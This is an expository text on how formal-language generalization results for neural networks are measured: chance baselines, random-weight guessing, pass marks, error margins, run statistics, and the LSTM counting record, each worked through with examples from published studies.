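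Even when a test has equal numbers of legal and illegal strings, length can still be a cue. In Unmarked Reversal, one of the FLaRe languages, the legal strings are the binary palindromes of even length, such as `001100`. A network that accepts every string of even length gets all the legal strings right without comparing any symbols. It also rejects slightly more than half of the illegal ones, because about half of the random strings and about four in seven of the edited strings have an odd length. Its score should therefore be 76 or 77%. The full results of Butoi and colleagues cover sixteen training settings for simple recurrent networks and LSTMs, and in twelve of these the best of ten runs scored exactly 76.3%. These networks had probably learned little about the language except to check for even length.

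### The parity score in FLaRe

FLaRe's test strings are spread almost evenly over the lengths 0 to 500, which include the training range of 0 to 40. A network that is perfect on those 41 lengths and tosses a coin on the other 460 has an expected score of

$$\frac{41}{501} \times 1 + \frac{460}{501} \times \frac{1}{2} \approx 0.541.$$

For a claim about longer strings, the chance level is therefore about 54%, not 50%. The transformers averaged 56% on parity, only two points above that. The best transformer run in the expressivity column reached 60%, which is what a network would score if it were perfect up to about 100 symbols and guessed on longer strings.

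One network in the full results shows how such a score can arise. It had the best validation result among the transformers trained with next-symbol labels and short validation strings. It got 95.3% right on new strings of up to 40 symbols, but only 55.9% on the long test. If it did equally well on the short strings in that test, it got about 52% of the longer ones right.

Even that small advantage over a coin may not come from computing parity. To generate legal strings, Butoi and colleagues give equal probability to every option at each state of the automaton, and *odd* has one more option than *even* because a string may end there. For a fixed length, this method favors strings that keep the automaton in *even* for more steps. As a result, only about 48% of the symbols in long legal strings are 1s, compared with 50% in the illegal strings that are drawn at random. A rule that accepts any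 string with fewer than 49% 1s would score about 55% on the whole test without checking whether the number of 1s is odd. The rule only compares totals, which transformers do well, as their results on Majority show. It is unknown whether these transformers used this cue, but a score in the mid-fifties can't rule it out.

### Significance depends on the baseline

A guesser's score varies from test to test. On n independent questions with a probability c of guessing each one correctly, the standard error of the score is

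$$\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n}}.$$

For FLaRe's 5,010 test strings and c = 0.5, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, so random guessing would score between 48.6% and 51.4% about 95% of the time. A score of 54% is more than five standard errors above 50%, which is overwhelming evidence that the network is not guessing at random on every string. But it is no evidence that the network can handle parity beyond its training range, and a larger test would not change that, even though it would make the result more statistically significant.

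The standard error also reflects only the variation from the choice of test strings, but retraining the network from different starting weights changes the score too. For the ten transformers that averaged 56%, the standard deviation between runs was about three points, so the average is uncertain by about one point.

Picking the best of many attempts raises the chance level further. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, studied this problem in tests of large language models, where researchers often try many prompts on a small set of questions and report the best score. They argue that the best of t prompts should face the best of t random guessers. If F(k) is the probability that one guesser gets at most k of n questions right, the expected score of the best guesser is

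$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n} k\,\left[F(k)^t - F(k-1)^t\right].$$

The bracket is the probability that the best of the t guessers gets exactly k right, which happens when all of them score at most k but not all score at most k − 1. With 100 yes-or-no questions and ten guessers, the expected best score is 57.5%. With 1,000 questions, the expected best score reaches 57.5% only with more than 10,000 guessers.

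The same method gives the probability of reaching any score by guessing. One guesser gets 60 or more out of 100 about 3% of the time, which many researchers would call significant. The best of ten guessers does so about 25% of the time. Yauney and Mimno ran 288 experiments with six language models and 16 tasks, choosing the best of up to 200 prompts each time. The best prompt beat uniform guessing in 255 experiments, but in 56 of those it did not beat the stronger baseline. The correction applies only to the questions used to choose the prompt. If the researcher then tests the chosen prompt once on fresh questions, ordinary chance is the right comparison.

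FLaRe's expressivity column needs this correction because it reports the best of forty runs, chosen by their test scores. The effect on pure guessing is small because the test is large, and the best of forty coins would score about 51.5%. The correction matters more next to a realistic baseline. The validation strings for that column had up to 80 symbols, and a network that was perfect up to 80 and guessed beyond would average 58.1%. The best of forty such networks would score about 59.5%, compared with the transformer's 60%. The real transformers were less accurate than this on strings of up to 80 symbols. In the setting that produced the 60% run, the network with the best validation result got only 77% of its validation strings right. Still, a network can score 60% without any skill beyond 80 symbols.

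### Rescaled accuracy

Chance levels differ between tasks, so researchers sometimes rescale accuracy to put chance at 0 and a perfect score at 1:

$$\text{rescaled accuracy} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - c}{1 - c}.$$

In the main experiment of Delétang and colleagues, the best transformer scored 52.0% on Parity Check and 61.9% on Cycle Navigation. Parity Check has two possible answers and Cycle Navigation has five, so chance is 50% on the first and 20% on the second. When rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, these similar-looking scores become 0.04 and 0.52.

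Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) had more reason to rescale accuracy in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*. They trained networks to add a list of numbers modulo m, with nine values of m from 2 to 100, and tested them on lists twice as long as the longest in training. Uniform guessing scores 50% for m = 2, which is parity, and 1% for m = 100, so raw accuracies would be hard to compare across values of m.

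The formula doesn't specify c, and the choice can change the result a great deal. The best LSTM on Unmarked Reversal scored 88.4%. Its rescaled accuracy is 0.77 if the baseline is uniform guessing, but 0.51 if the baseline is the even-length rule, which scores 76.3%. Rescaling also magnifies noise. With c = 0.5, it doubles both the distance from chance and the standard error. A reader who sees only a rescaled accuracy of 0.02 can't tell how many test strings it is based on.

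Scores below chance can also go unreported. Ebrahimi and colleagues' table has no negative values, though a guessing network should score slightly below chance about half the time, so they probably replaced negative scores with zero. This is harmless for small deviations, but a network that gave the wrong parity for every long string would also appear as 0, even though it must have computed the parity correctly before reversing the answer.

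### What a score at chance leaves open

A model can score 0 on this scale and still have learned a good deal. In one setting of Ebrahimi and colleagues, 549 training strings were enough for a transformer to learn parity on strings of up to ten symbols. On strings twice as long, its rescaled accuracy was 0.00, even when it was trained on all the available data.

A nearly correct computation can also score no better than random guessing on Parity. Suppose a network tracks the parity of a 500-symbol string but always misses the first symbol. Missing a 1 flips the answer, and the first symbol of a random string is a 1 half the time, so the network's expected accuracy is exactly 50% even though it processes the other 499 symbols correctly. The same fault would hardly affect accuracy on Majority, since one symbol rarely decides which digit is more frequent.

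The cutoff between accepting and rejecting can also cause a chance-level score. A recognizer might give every legal string a probability of 0.4 and every illegal string 0.3. With the usual cutoff of 0.5, it would reject everything and score 50% on a test with equal numbers of both. Moving the cutoff to 0.35 would raise the score to 100% without changing the network's weights.

### Guessing the weights

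The baselines so far come from guessing the answers, but one can also guess the network's weights. In *Evaluating Benchmark Problems by Random Guessing* (1999), Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio took tests that researchers had used to compare training methods for recurrent networks and solved many of them this way, without any training. Bengio had used several of these tests in his earlier work.

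The search draws every weight of a chosen network design at random between −100 and 100, then runs the network on 100 training strings, 50 from each class. If the final output is within 0.1 of the target on every string, the search stops and tests the network on 100 new strings. Otherwise, it draws new weights. The strings had 500 to 600 symbols, longer than in most earlier experiments, and each result is an average over at least ten searches. The networks that passed also classified at least 99% of the new strings correctly. This is not surprising, because a network that guessed each class at random would pass all 100 training strings with a probability of 2^−100.

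Two of the tasks require a network to remember information from the start of a string. In the latch problem, the first input determines the class and the rest is noise, so the network has to hold one bit for hundreds of steps. In the 2-sequence problem, the first one or three inputs carry the information. The small network in the table has one to three fully connected hidden units. The sparse network has ten, each connected only to the input, the output and itself.

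| Task | Network | Average trials | Earlier methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latch, first inputs adjustable | one unit | 6 | 1,600 |
| Latch, first inputs fixed | one unit | 22 | 1,600 on the easier version above |
| 2-sequence, one informative input | small | 1,247 | – |
| | sparse | 718 | – |
| 2-sequence, three informative inputs | – | 68,000 | 2,900 |
| Parity | small | 2,906 | 3,400, with 12% errors |
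| | sparse | 2,797 | |
| | sparse, no self-connections | 250 | |
| Parity with noisy inputs | small | 41,400 | about the same as without noise |
| Tomita 1: only 1s | small | 182 | 23,000–46,000 |
| | sparse | 288 | |
| Tomita 2: the pair 10, repeated | small | 1,511 | 77,000–200,000 |
| | sparse | 17,953 | |
| Tomita 4: no 000 anywhere | small | 13,833 | 46,000–210,000 |
| | sparse | 35,610 | |

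If a share s of all possible weight settings solves a task, guessing needs 1/s trials on average. Parity took 250 trials, so about one random network in 250 computes parity over more than 500 symbols. Schmidhuber and colleagues explain such results by saying that solutions are dense in weight space and the exact values hardly matter. The easier latch problem has only three weights to guess, and getting their signs right, one of eight combinations, is almost enough. Drawing weights from a wide range probably also helps, because large weights push each unit's output to one extreme, where it acts as a switch. A few switches connected at random make a small random automaton, and parity needs an automaton with just two states.

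For the Tomita languages, the last two columns of the table count trials for guessing and training strings for the earlier methods. A trial is one draw of weights, which the experimenter may have to check on between one and 100 strings. If every trial used all 100, guessing would have needed 18,200 strings for Tomita 1, still fewer than the earlier methods. It would have needed about 151,000 for Tomita 2, which is within the earlier range, and about 1.4 million for Tomita 4, far above it. If each trial ended at the first mistake, a typical bad network would fail after about two strings, and guessing would have needed fewer strings than the earlier methods for all three languages. The chapter doesn't say which checking procedure the researchers used.

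Other differences affect the comparison in both directions. A guessing trial needs no error signals or weight updates, so it takes less computation than a training step on the same strings. But the guessing experiments used strings of more than 500 symbols, while the earlier Tomita experiments trained on strings of at most ten. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent also gives reasonable results on their networks when the strings are that short. They also do not describe how they made their illegal strings. If they drew them at random, a typical illegal string for Tomita 4 would contain 000 nearly 70 times, and a network would have to detect only one occurrence.

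Guessing did badly when the task required precise weights. On the 2-sequence problem with three real-valued inputs to recognize, guessing took 68,000 trials, while a competing training method had needed 2,900. Noise on the inputs made parity about fourteen times harder to solve by guessing but hardly affected the competing method. The latch problem also includes noise, but it is not an obstacle there because one strong connection can hold the stored bit against small disturbances. In parity, a misread input at any step reverses the answer.

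Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, in *LSTM Can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems*, an earlier report of many of the same results, call a task trivial if random search solves it quickly. They contrast such tasks with the adding problem, in which the network reads a long list of real numbers and must output the sum of the two that are marked. Random search failed to solve it within a reasonable time with every design they tried. When the lists had at least 100 entries, their LSTM learned the task from about 74,000 training sequences and made at most three errors on 2,560 new ones. They were promoting a new architecture, so they had an interest in showing that the older tests were too easy, but anyone can repeat the random-search experiments.

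Schmidhuber and colleagues propose guessing as a first check on a benchmark, not as a way to train networks, and advise researchers to include it routinely in their comparisons. They also want new tasks on which simple random search fails, and suggest using inputs and outputs that are real-valued or spread over many units. Their advice applies to a task and a network together, because a task that is easy to guess with one network design may still be a useful test for another. The advice doesn't account for noise or extra inputs, which can defeat guessing without making the rule harder.

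Two decades later, *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing* (Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu, 2020) turned the check into a general method for tasks in which a network controls a simulated machine. Oller and colleagues drew 10,000 random networks for each of three designs, ran each network 20 times and studied the whole distribution of scores. In CartPole, a popular test in which the network must balance a pole on a moving cart, more than 3% of the simplest networks reached the score that counts as solving it. They conclude that CartPole is trivial and probably unsuitable for testing sophisticated algorithms.

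### Random layers with trained ends

Guessing every weight is impractical for networks with tens of thousands of weights, unless solutions are very common. A more practical baseline for large networks is to keep most weights random and train the rest. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze the internal layers of a two-layer transformer at their random starting values. They trained only the embeddings, which turn each symbol and position into a list of numbers, and the output layer, which turns the final list into an answer.

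One of their tasks was to recognize balanced brackets of one kind in strings of up to 60 symbols. The figures below are medians of ten runs, and the width is the number of entries in each list.

| Trained parts | Width | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings and output layer | 1,024 | 100% |
| Output layer only | 1,024 | 92.3% |
| Embeddings and output layer | 16 | 87.3% |
| Everything | 1,024 | 92.3% |
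| Everything | 16 | 100% |

When only the output layer was trained, the network could adjust about 4,000 weights and all earlier weights stayed random, yet it matched the fully trained network of the same width. A score of 92% on this test is therefore no evidence that training has built a bracket-matching procedure inside the network. Even 100% does not show that the internal layers learned anything, since random layers reached it once the embeddings were trained. Zhong and Andreas conclude that a transformer has some algorithmic abilities before training and that the right encoding of the input makes them usable.

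The baseline score of a network with only its output layer trained varies greatly from task to task, so an experimenter has to measure it each time. The network scored 17.7% when it had to look up a value given earlier in the input. On addition modulo 199, it memorized 47.9% of its training examples but got only 0.4% of new ones right, which is about chance (0.5% for uniform guessing).

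## Pass marks, error margins and averages

Researchers have to choose a pass mark, the lowest score at which they call a task solved. Trained networks are seldom perfect, so most scoring rules allow some mistakes. Some rules give credit for partly correct outputs or accept a small share of wrong predictions, while others check only the most common strings or average over many lengths and training runs. Under any of these rules, a network that only approximates a language can pass.

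### Correct symbols and correct strings

Token accuracy is the share of output symbols that a network gets right. Whole-string accuracy, also called exact match, is the share of outputs with no wrong symbols. If a network gets each symbol right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all n symbols of an output right with probability p^n.

| Token accuracy | Whole strings right, 10 symbols | 50 symbols | 500 symbols |
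|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34.9% | 0.5% | practically none |
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 60.6% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 95.1% |

To get 90% of its 500-symbol outputs entirely right, a network would need a token accuracy of about 99.98%.

If a model has a token accuracy of 99% on strings of 100 symbols, its whole-string accuracy can be anywhere from 0%, if every string contains exactly one error, to 99%, if one string in a hundred is wrong in every symbol. It would be about 37% (0.99^100) if errors were independent, but real errors rarely are.

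Delétang and colleagues score networks by token accuracy. For their seven tasks with one-symbol answers, this is the same as whole-string accuracy, but for the others the two can differ widely. In Bucket Sort, for example, the best transformer scored 91.9% and so counts as a success. A sorted string over five symbols consists of five blocks, and a network that counts each symbol only approximately will make its mistakes near the four boundaries between them. If each boundary is ten places off in a string of 500 symbols, 40 symbols are wrong and the token accuracy is 92%, even though the network never sorts a string correctly. We can't tell from the real transformer's score whether it behaved like this.

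A printed score of 100.0 doesn't rule out errors, because it may be rounded up from 99.95. At a token accuracy of 99.95%, about 22% of 500-symbol outputs contain at least one error if errors are independent.

### The 90% mark

The pass mark in that experiment is 90%, averaged over all test lengths from 41 to 500. Suppose that a task has a yes-or-no answer, and that a network is perfect up to length L and tosses a coin on anything longer. Its expected score is

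$$\frac{(L-40)+\tfrac{1}{2}(500-L)}{460}=\frac{420+L}{920}.$$

A network that is perfect up to length 408 scores 90% and passes, although it can't do the task on the last 92 lengths. One that is perfect up to 400, ten times the length of the longest training string, scores 89.1% and fails. One that is perfect up to 80 handles strings twice as long as any in training, but it averages only 54%, close to what guessing would score.

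The result also depends on the maximum length tested. If the maximum were 100, a network that was perfect up to 88 symbols would pass. If it were 1,000, the network that is perfect up to 408 would score 69%. An average of 90% can come from a sudden breakdown or from errors on one string in ten at every length. Plots of accuracy against length, which Delétang and colleagues also provide, distinguish the two.

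They don't require a perfect score because accuracy sometimes declines slightly with length, even on tasks they count as solved. They attribute this decline to small numerical errors that build up over hundreds of steps. A network with the right mechanism could lose a few points this way, but a network with a different, approximate mechanism could lose just as many.

The choice of 90% as the pass mark affects few of the paper's conclusions. Of the 75 scores in the main table, 29 reach the mark, and 24 of those are 100.0. Raising it to 95% would change only one verdict, the transformer's pass on Bucket Sort.

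### A margin of half a percent

Pass marks for the same language vary widely between studies. *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2023) lists two earlier results for LSTMs on a^n b^n. Gers and Schmidhuber (2001) trained on n up to 30 and reported success up to 1,000. Weiss and colleagues (2018) trained on n up to 100 and found that their network accepted illegal strings from n = 256. These limits can't be compared directly because Gers and Schmidhuber checked only whether the network predicted the right next symbols in legal strings, while Weiss and colleagues trained a classifier to accept or reject whole strings, including illegal ones.

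Lan and colleagues propose a common measure, BLISS (Benchmark for Language Induction from Small Sets). It gives a network a higher score for passing a larger test after training on less data. In their experiments the index is

$$B=\max\{\,b : |C| = 1000/b,\;\; |T| = 1000\,b,\;\; M(T,\varepsilon)=1\,\},$$

where C is the training set, T is the test set, and M(T, ε) = 1 means that the network meets the accuracy standard on the test set with an error margin of ε. An index of 2 means that a network trained on 500 strings passed a test of 2,000. The researchers used training sets of 1,000, 500, 250 and 100 strings, so the possible scores are 1, 2, 4, 10 and "below 1".

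The networks are language models trained only on legal strings, drawn at random from a probabilistic grammar. They are then tested on the next longer strings, with none skipped. For a^n b^n, the longest of the 100 training strings had n = 20, so the test covered every n from 21 to 10,020.

BLISS has two accuracy measures. Deterministic accuracy applies to languages such as a^n b^n, in which part of each string is fully predictable. It is the share of predictable steps at which the model gives most of its probability to the correct next symbol. Categorical accuracy applies to the Dyck languages, in which a new bracket can open at any point. It is the share of steps at which the model gives a probability above ε to every legal next symbol and to no illegal one.

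In a^n b^n, the first b is followed by n − 1 more b's and then the end marker, all of which are predictable. A model that always predicts b gets every one of these steps right except the last. Over the 10,000 test strings it makes 10,000 mistakes in about 50 million predictable steps, an accuracy of 99.98%. With an error margin of 0.5%, it earns the highest possible index, 10, without counting anything. Lan and colleagues warn of this problem, but it is not entirely clear from their description whether the margin applies to each string or to the test as a whole. Their warning makes sense only if the errors are pooled, because with a margin for each string the always-b model would fail for every n below 200.

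They therefore calculated every score twice, with a margin of 0.5% and with none. In the table, the score with the margin comes first.

| Language | LSTM | Stack-LSTM | Baby-NTM | MDLRNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a^n b^n | 10 / <1 | 10 / <1 | 10 / 1 | 10 / 10 |
| a^n b^n c^n | <1 / <1 | 2 / <1 | 10 / <1 | <1 / <1 |
| a^n b^n c^n d^n | <1 / <1 | 1 / <1 | 4 / <1 | <1 / <1 |
| a^n b^m c^(n+m) | <1 / <1 | 10 / <1 | 4 / <1 | 4 / 4 |
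| Dyck-1 | <1 / <1 | <1 / <1 | <1 / <1 | 2 / 2 |
| Dyck-2 | <1 / <1 | <1 / <1 | <1 / <1 | <1 / <1 |

The Stack-LSTM is an LSTM with a stack, and the Baby-NTM is a recurrent network with a more flexible external memory. All four networks get the top score on a^n b^n with the margin, but only the MDLRNN keeps that score without it. Over the whole table, the margin reduces the number of failures from 20 to 12.

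The MDLRNN is a recurrent network trained for minimum description length. The researchers minimize the number of bits needed to describe the network plus the number needed to encode the training data with its help. Ordinary training minimizes only the second number, which is the prediction loss. A more complicated network therefore scores better only if its predictions save more bits than its description adds. The sum has no usable gradient, so the researchers search for good networks with an evolutionary algorithm. The network they found for a^n b^n has a single hidden unit, which works as a counter. It made no mistakes on any n up to 35,000, where they stopped the test.

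Lan and colleagues had developed this training method in earlier work with a fourth researcher. An index based on small training sets suits the method well, but it still fails on half of the languages in their table. On a^n b^n c^n it scores below 1 even with the margin. By the same pooled calculation, a program that always repeats the last symbol would score 10, because it misses only the first c and the end marker. The researchers blame the evolutionary search, which in earlier experiments missed networks with better description lengths that a person could build by hand.

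With a margin of zero, a network fails if it makes a single mistake anywhere in the test, so an LSTM that counts correctly well beyond its training range can get the same "below 1" result as the always-b model. For the Dyck languages, a network with a softmax, the usual final layer of a language model, will find it nearly impossible to meet this standard because a softmax gives every symbol a probability above zero. The largest n up to which a network makes no mistakes is a more informative figure. Lan and colleagues plot this for a^n b^n with n up to 1,000. The MDLRNN and the Baby-NTM both reach the limit, though the Baby-NTM needs about a hundred times as much data. The other two networks fail on strings not much longer than those they were trained on.

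### The 25 most frequent strings

Restricting a test to common strings can have the same effect as an error margin. A dispute over this concerns McCoy and Griffiths's *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2025). They wanted a neural network to learn formal languages from as few examples as the Bayesian program that Yang and Piantadosi presented in *One model for the learning of language* (2022). That program looks for a simple description of the language that fits the examples well.

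McCoy and Griffiths generated 25,000 artificial languages, favoring simple ones, and used them to tune an LSTM's starting weights. For each language, they trained a copy of the network on a few strings, tested the copy, and adjusted the original's weights so that a new copy would learn that language better. They then trained the tuned network on 56 other languages, using between 1 and 10,000 strings of each. To reach a given level of performance, it needed about as many strings as the Bayesian program, while an LSTM with random starting weights needed about ten times as many.

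The measure of learning was an F-score, which they took over from Yang and Piantadosi. McCoy and Griffiths (2023) give its definition in the preprint of the paper:

$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Precision P is the share of the model's 25 most probable strings that belong to the language. Recall R is the share of the language's 25 most probable strings that appear when the model generates a million strings.

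In a^n b^n, the 25 most probable strings are those with n from 1 to 25. Each value of n is two thirds as likely as the one before, so only about one in 25,000 strings in the data is longer. A model can therefore get a perfect F-score without producing a correct string with n above 25.

Tarshish and colleagues (2026) tested longer strings in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*. Two of the four researchers, Lan and Katzir, had also created BLISS. The team took one of the 40 prepared networks that McCoy and Griffiths had published, trained it by the original procedure and checked it on every n from 1 to 1,000. To pass on a given n, the network had to make the end marker its most probable prediction at the right step and at no other.

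| Language | Training strings | Largest n in training | F-score | Largest n with correct ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a^n b^n | 10 | 4 | 0.68 | 51 |
| | 100 | 9 | 0.84 | 39 |
| | 1,000 | 16 | 1 | 38 |
| | 10,000 | 25 | 1 | 42 |
| | 100,000 | 37 | 1 | 45 |
| a^n b^n c^n | 10 | 8 | 0.83 | 21 |
| | 100 | 11 | 0.71 | 15 |
| | 1,000 | 20 | 1 | 38 |
| | 10,000 | 27 | 1 | 66 |
| | 100,000 | 30 | 1 | 82 |

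Beyond these limits, the network predicted the end of the string too early, and the error grew with n. The Bayesian program found the exact rule for both languages, so it would be right for every n. With 1,000 or more training strings, the F-score is 1 for both learners, so it can't show this difference. With 10,000 strings of a^n b^n, the score also can't show whether the network generalizes to new lengths, because the training data already extend to n = 25.

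One result also favors McCoy and Griffiths. After training on ten strings with n no higher than 4, the network ended strings correctly up to n = 51, almost thirteen times its training range, even though it had the lowest F-score in the table. The two measures can diverge because the ending test only checks which symbol is most probable after a correct prefix, whereas the F-score depends on complete strings that the model generates itself, where even a modest probability of a wrong symbol lowers the score.

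Well and colleagues also argue that the method only gives the network good starting weights, whereas a Bayesian prior would have to stay in force throughout training. They add that a true Bayesian learner should resist overfitting, and the network did not. When they trained it for longer than the 6 to 15 passes through the data that McCoy and Griffiths had used, its predictions on new strings got worse, most clearly for languages whose test sets shared few strings with the training data.

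The objection about the F-score seems right but limited. McCoy and Griffiths described correctly what the score measures, applied it to both learners, and averaged it over 56 languages, while the ending test covers two. Their finding that preparation reduces the data needed to learn common strings still stands. The F-score can't support the stronger claim that the prepared network learns the same rules as the Bayesian program. McCoy and Griffiths do not appear to have published a reply, though Well and colleagues thank them for comments on an earlier version.

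### Best run and average run

A researcher who trains the same network several times, from different random starting weights, also has to decide how to summarize the scores. Delétang and colleagues report the best of ten runs in their main table, arguing that it better indicates whether an architecture can learn the right algorithm at all. Of the 75 combinations of task and architecture, 29 reach 90% by the best run but only 20 by the mean. The Tape-RNN is affected most, solving four context-sensitive tasks by its best run but only one by its mean. The transformer also solves Bucket Sort by its best run but not by its mean.

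But the mean may not match the accuracy of any single network. On Parity Check, the simple recurrent network has a mean of 95.5% and a standard deviation of 14.2 points. Nine runs at 100% and one at 55% would produce these figures. Reading the mean as the accuracy of a typical network would suggest that simple recurrent networks are slightly unreliable at parity, when most of them are perfect and an occasional one barely generalizes beyond the training range.

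Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied this kind of variation on a much larger scale. In their counting task, a transformer receives two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and must write every number from the first to the second. They trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested on sequences of 60. For each size of network, they used 250 random seeds, which are numbers that fix the random choices in training, such as the starting weights.

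At many sizes, the scores formed two clusters, with runs that handled the longer sequences well in one and the rest in the other. With a single layer, every run was almost perfect within the training range but failed at length 60. With two layers, about three quarters of the runs succeeded. In the largest networks, the cluster of failures disappeared.

When Zhao and colleagues widened a four-layer network, its mean accuracy fell and then rose. Among the runs that scored at least 50%, however, accuracy rose steadily with width. The mean dipped because fewer runs succeeded, which cannot be seen from a single summary score.

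The statistics therefore measure different things. The last column shows their values for the example of nine runs at 100% and one at 55%, with a pass mark of 90%.

| Statistic | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Best run | Can training find a good solution at all? | 100% |
| Mean | What score should one expect from one new run? | 95.5% |
| Median | What does a typical run score? | 100% |
| Share of runs that pass | How reliably does training find a good solution? | 90% |
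| Mean of the runs that pass | How good is the solution once training has found it? | 100% |

The best result also depends on the number of runs. If one run in ten succeeds, a researcher who trains ten networks has a 65% chance of at least one success, and one who trains thirty has a 96% chance. Comparing best results is fair only if each architecture gets the same number of runs.

### Thresholds and apparent jumps

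A pass mark can make gradual progress look sudden. In the calculation for yes-or-no tasks, a network whose limit rises from 400 to 408 symbols gains less than a percentage point of accuracy, but its result changes from failure to success. Whole-string accuracy can have a similar effect because of the p^n relation. If token accuracy on 50-symbol answers rises from 90% to 95%, whole-string accuracy only goes from 0.5% to 7.7%. A further rise in token accuracy to 99.9% takes whole-string accuracy to 95%.

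This effect is central to a dispute about large language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) claimed that some abilities are absent in smaller models, appear in larger ones, and cannot be predicted from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that many such jumps come from the researcher's choice of measure. It rescored the arithmetic answers of GPT-3 models by token edit distance, the number of edits between an answer and the correct one. The ability to add and multiply, which had seemed to appear suddenly under exact match, improved smoothly with model size under this measure.

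Several replies question whether partial credit measures the ability at all. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724, where the answer 2724 is only one edit away from correct but off by 7,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that on a word-unscrambling task, edit distance correlated poorly with exact match and hardly separated easy questions from hard ones.

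A continuous measure can also show progress where there is none. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) makes this point about the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. On a test with four options per question, each correct equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on the first option averages 1.5, while one that always gives each option one quarter averages 0.75. The score halves even though neither model uses the question. The same paper reports that some abilities stay at chance until a model's training loss falls below a certain threshold, and that this threshold remains under continuous measures.

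Wei and colleagues had tested three tasks with measures that give partial credit and still found the jumps. They concluded that exact-match scoring could not fully explain them.

Zhao and colleagues' results suggest how both sides can be partly right. They replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted symbol of each string, averaged over all strings. On an addition task the runs still fell into two clusters, so the threshold did not create the difference between success and failure. Runs on the counting task also formed visible clusters, though the failures were more spread out. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs mostly changed gradually. A researcher who trains one network of each size may see a sudden jump when one run fails and the next succeeds. The same experiment with other seeds can give a smooth curve.

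Exact match is a reasonable pass mark for formal languages, because a string either belongs to the language or does not. `aaabb` is one edit away from `aaabbb`, but it is just as invalid as any other string outside a^n b^n. Partial credit is useful for tracking progress during training or across network sizes. But a claim that a network has learned the rule should be based on whole-string accuracy, including the end marker, reported separately for each length and each run.

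## What success on longer strings shows

A training set for a^n b^n with n up to 30 contains only 30 different strings, which even a small network could memorize. The language has one string for each n, so no unseen strings remain in that range to test for memorization. Longer strings provide a test, because a memorized list doesn't contain them and a rule that caps n at the training maximum wrongly rejects them. Researchers therefore came to treat success beyond the training range as the main evidence that a network has learned a rule.

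A test on longer strings can't rule out that a model has learned a rule that works far beyond the training lengths and then fails. For example, conclusions about whether LSTMs can count changed with the length of the test strings.

### The LSTM counting record

Before the LSTM, recurrent networks generalized only slightly beyond the string lengths they were trained on. *Learning Context Sensitive Languages with LSTM Trained with Kalman Filters*, by Gers, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, cites an earlier design trained on a^n b^n c^n with n up to 10, whose best networks reached n = 12. In *Long Short-Term Memory Learns Context Free and Context Sensitive Languages*, Gers and Schmidhuber reported that LSTMs were, to their knowledge, the first recurrent networks to learn a context-sensitive language.

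Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, later trained LSTMs and GRUs on a^n b^n and a^n b^n c^n. Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, moved to Dyck-1, where the count can rise and fall any number of times. El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022), in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, repeated the Dyck-1 experiment and added strings ten times longer. The table gives the results for LSTMs, with the figures for Gers and Schmidhuber's 2001 paper taken from Lan and colleagues. "Next symbols" means next-symbol prediction on legal strings.

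| Study | Language | Training range | Tested up to | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gers and Schmidhuber | a^n b^n | n ≤ 30 | n = 1,000 | next symbols | all correct |
| | a^n b^n c^n | n ≤ 40 | n = 500 | next symbols | all correct |
| Weiss and colleagues | a^n b^n | n ≤ 100 | failure | accept or reject | correct to n = 256 |
| | a^n b^n c^n | n ≤ 50 | failure | accept or reject | correct to n = 100 |
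| Suzgun and colleagues | Dyck-1 | 2–50 symbols | 100 symbols | next symbols | nine of ten networks perfect |
| El-Naggar and colleagues | Dyck-1 | 2–50 symbols | 100 symbols | next symbols | at least 99.8% in every network |
| | Dyck-1 | 2–50 symbols | 1,000 symbols | next symbols | 0% in every network |

A result such as "correct up to n = 500" may only show where the test stopped. When Gers and colleagues trained LSTMs on a^n b^n c^n with n up to 10, the networks were correct up to n = 28 on average and 52 at best, and these figures are real limits. When the training strings went up to n = 40, the networks were still correct at n = 500, the longest length tested. The training method also made a large difference. With a Kalman filter, which uses information from all earlier training symbols at each update, networks trained on n up to 10 were correct up to n = 434 on average in one setting.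 In another setting, one network was correct up to n = 10,000, which was also the longest length tested.

A test on shorter strings can miss a failure on longer ones. Weiss and colleagues tested their a^n b^n LSTM on 1,000 random strings, with n up to 200 and up to two symbols added to or removed from each run of a's or b's. It scored 100%, but it failed just past n = 256. The apparent limit also depends on the criterion. Their GRU accepted a^n b^n up to n = 198, so a test with only legal strings would have put its limit there. But from n = 39, well within its training range, it also accepted strings with one b too many.

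The effect of test length is clearest for Dyck-1, because El-Naggar and colleagues tested the same ten networks on both shorter and longer strings. The networks were almost perfect on 5,000 strings of 52 to 100 symbols, but none of them got a single string right out of 100 strings of 1,000 symbols. Suzgun and colleagues had concluded that LSTMs "can indeed perform unbounded dynamic counting" from the shorter test alone, in which strings were at most twice as long as the longest in training.

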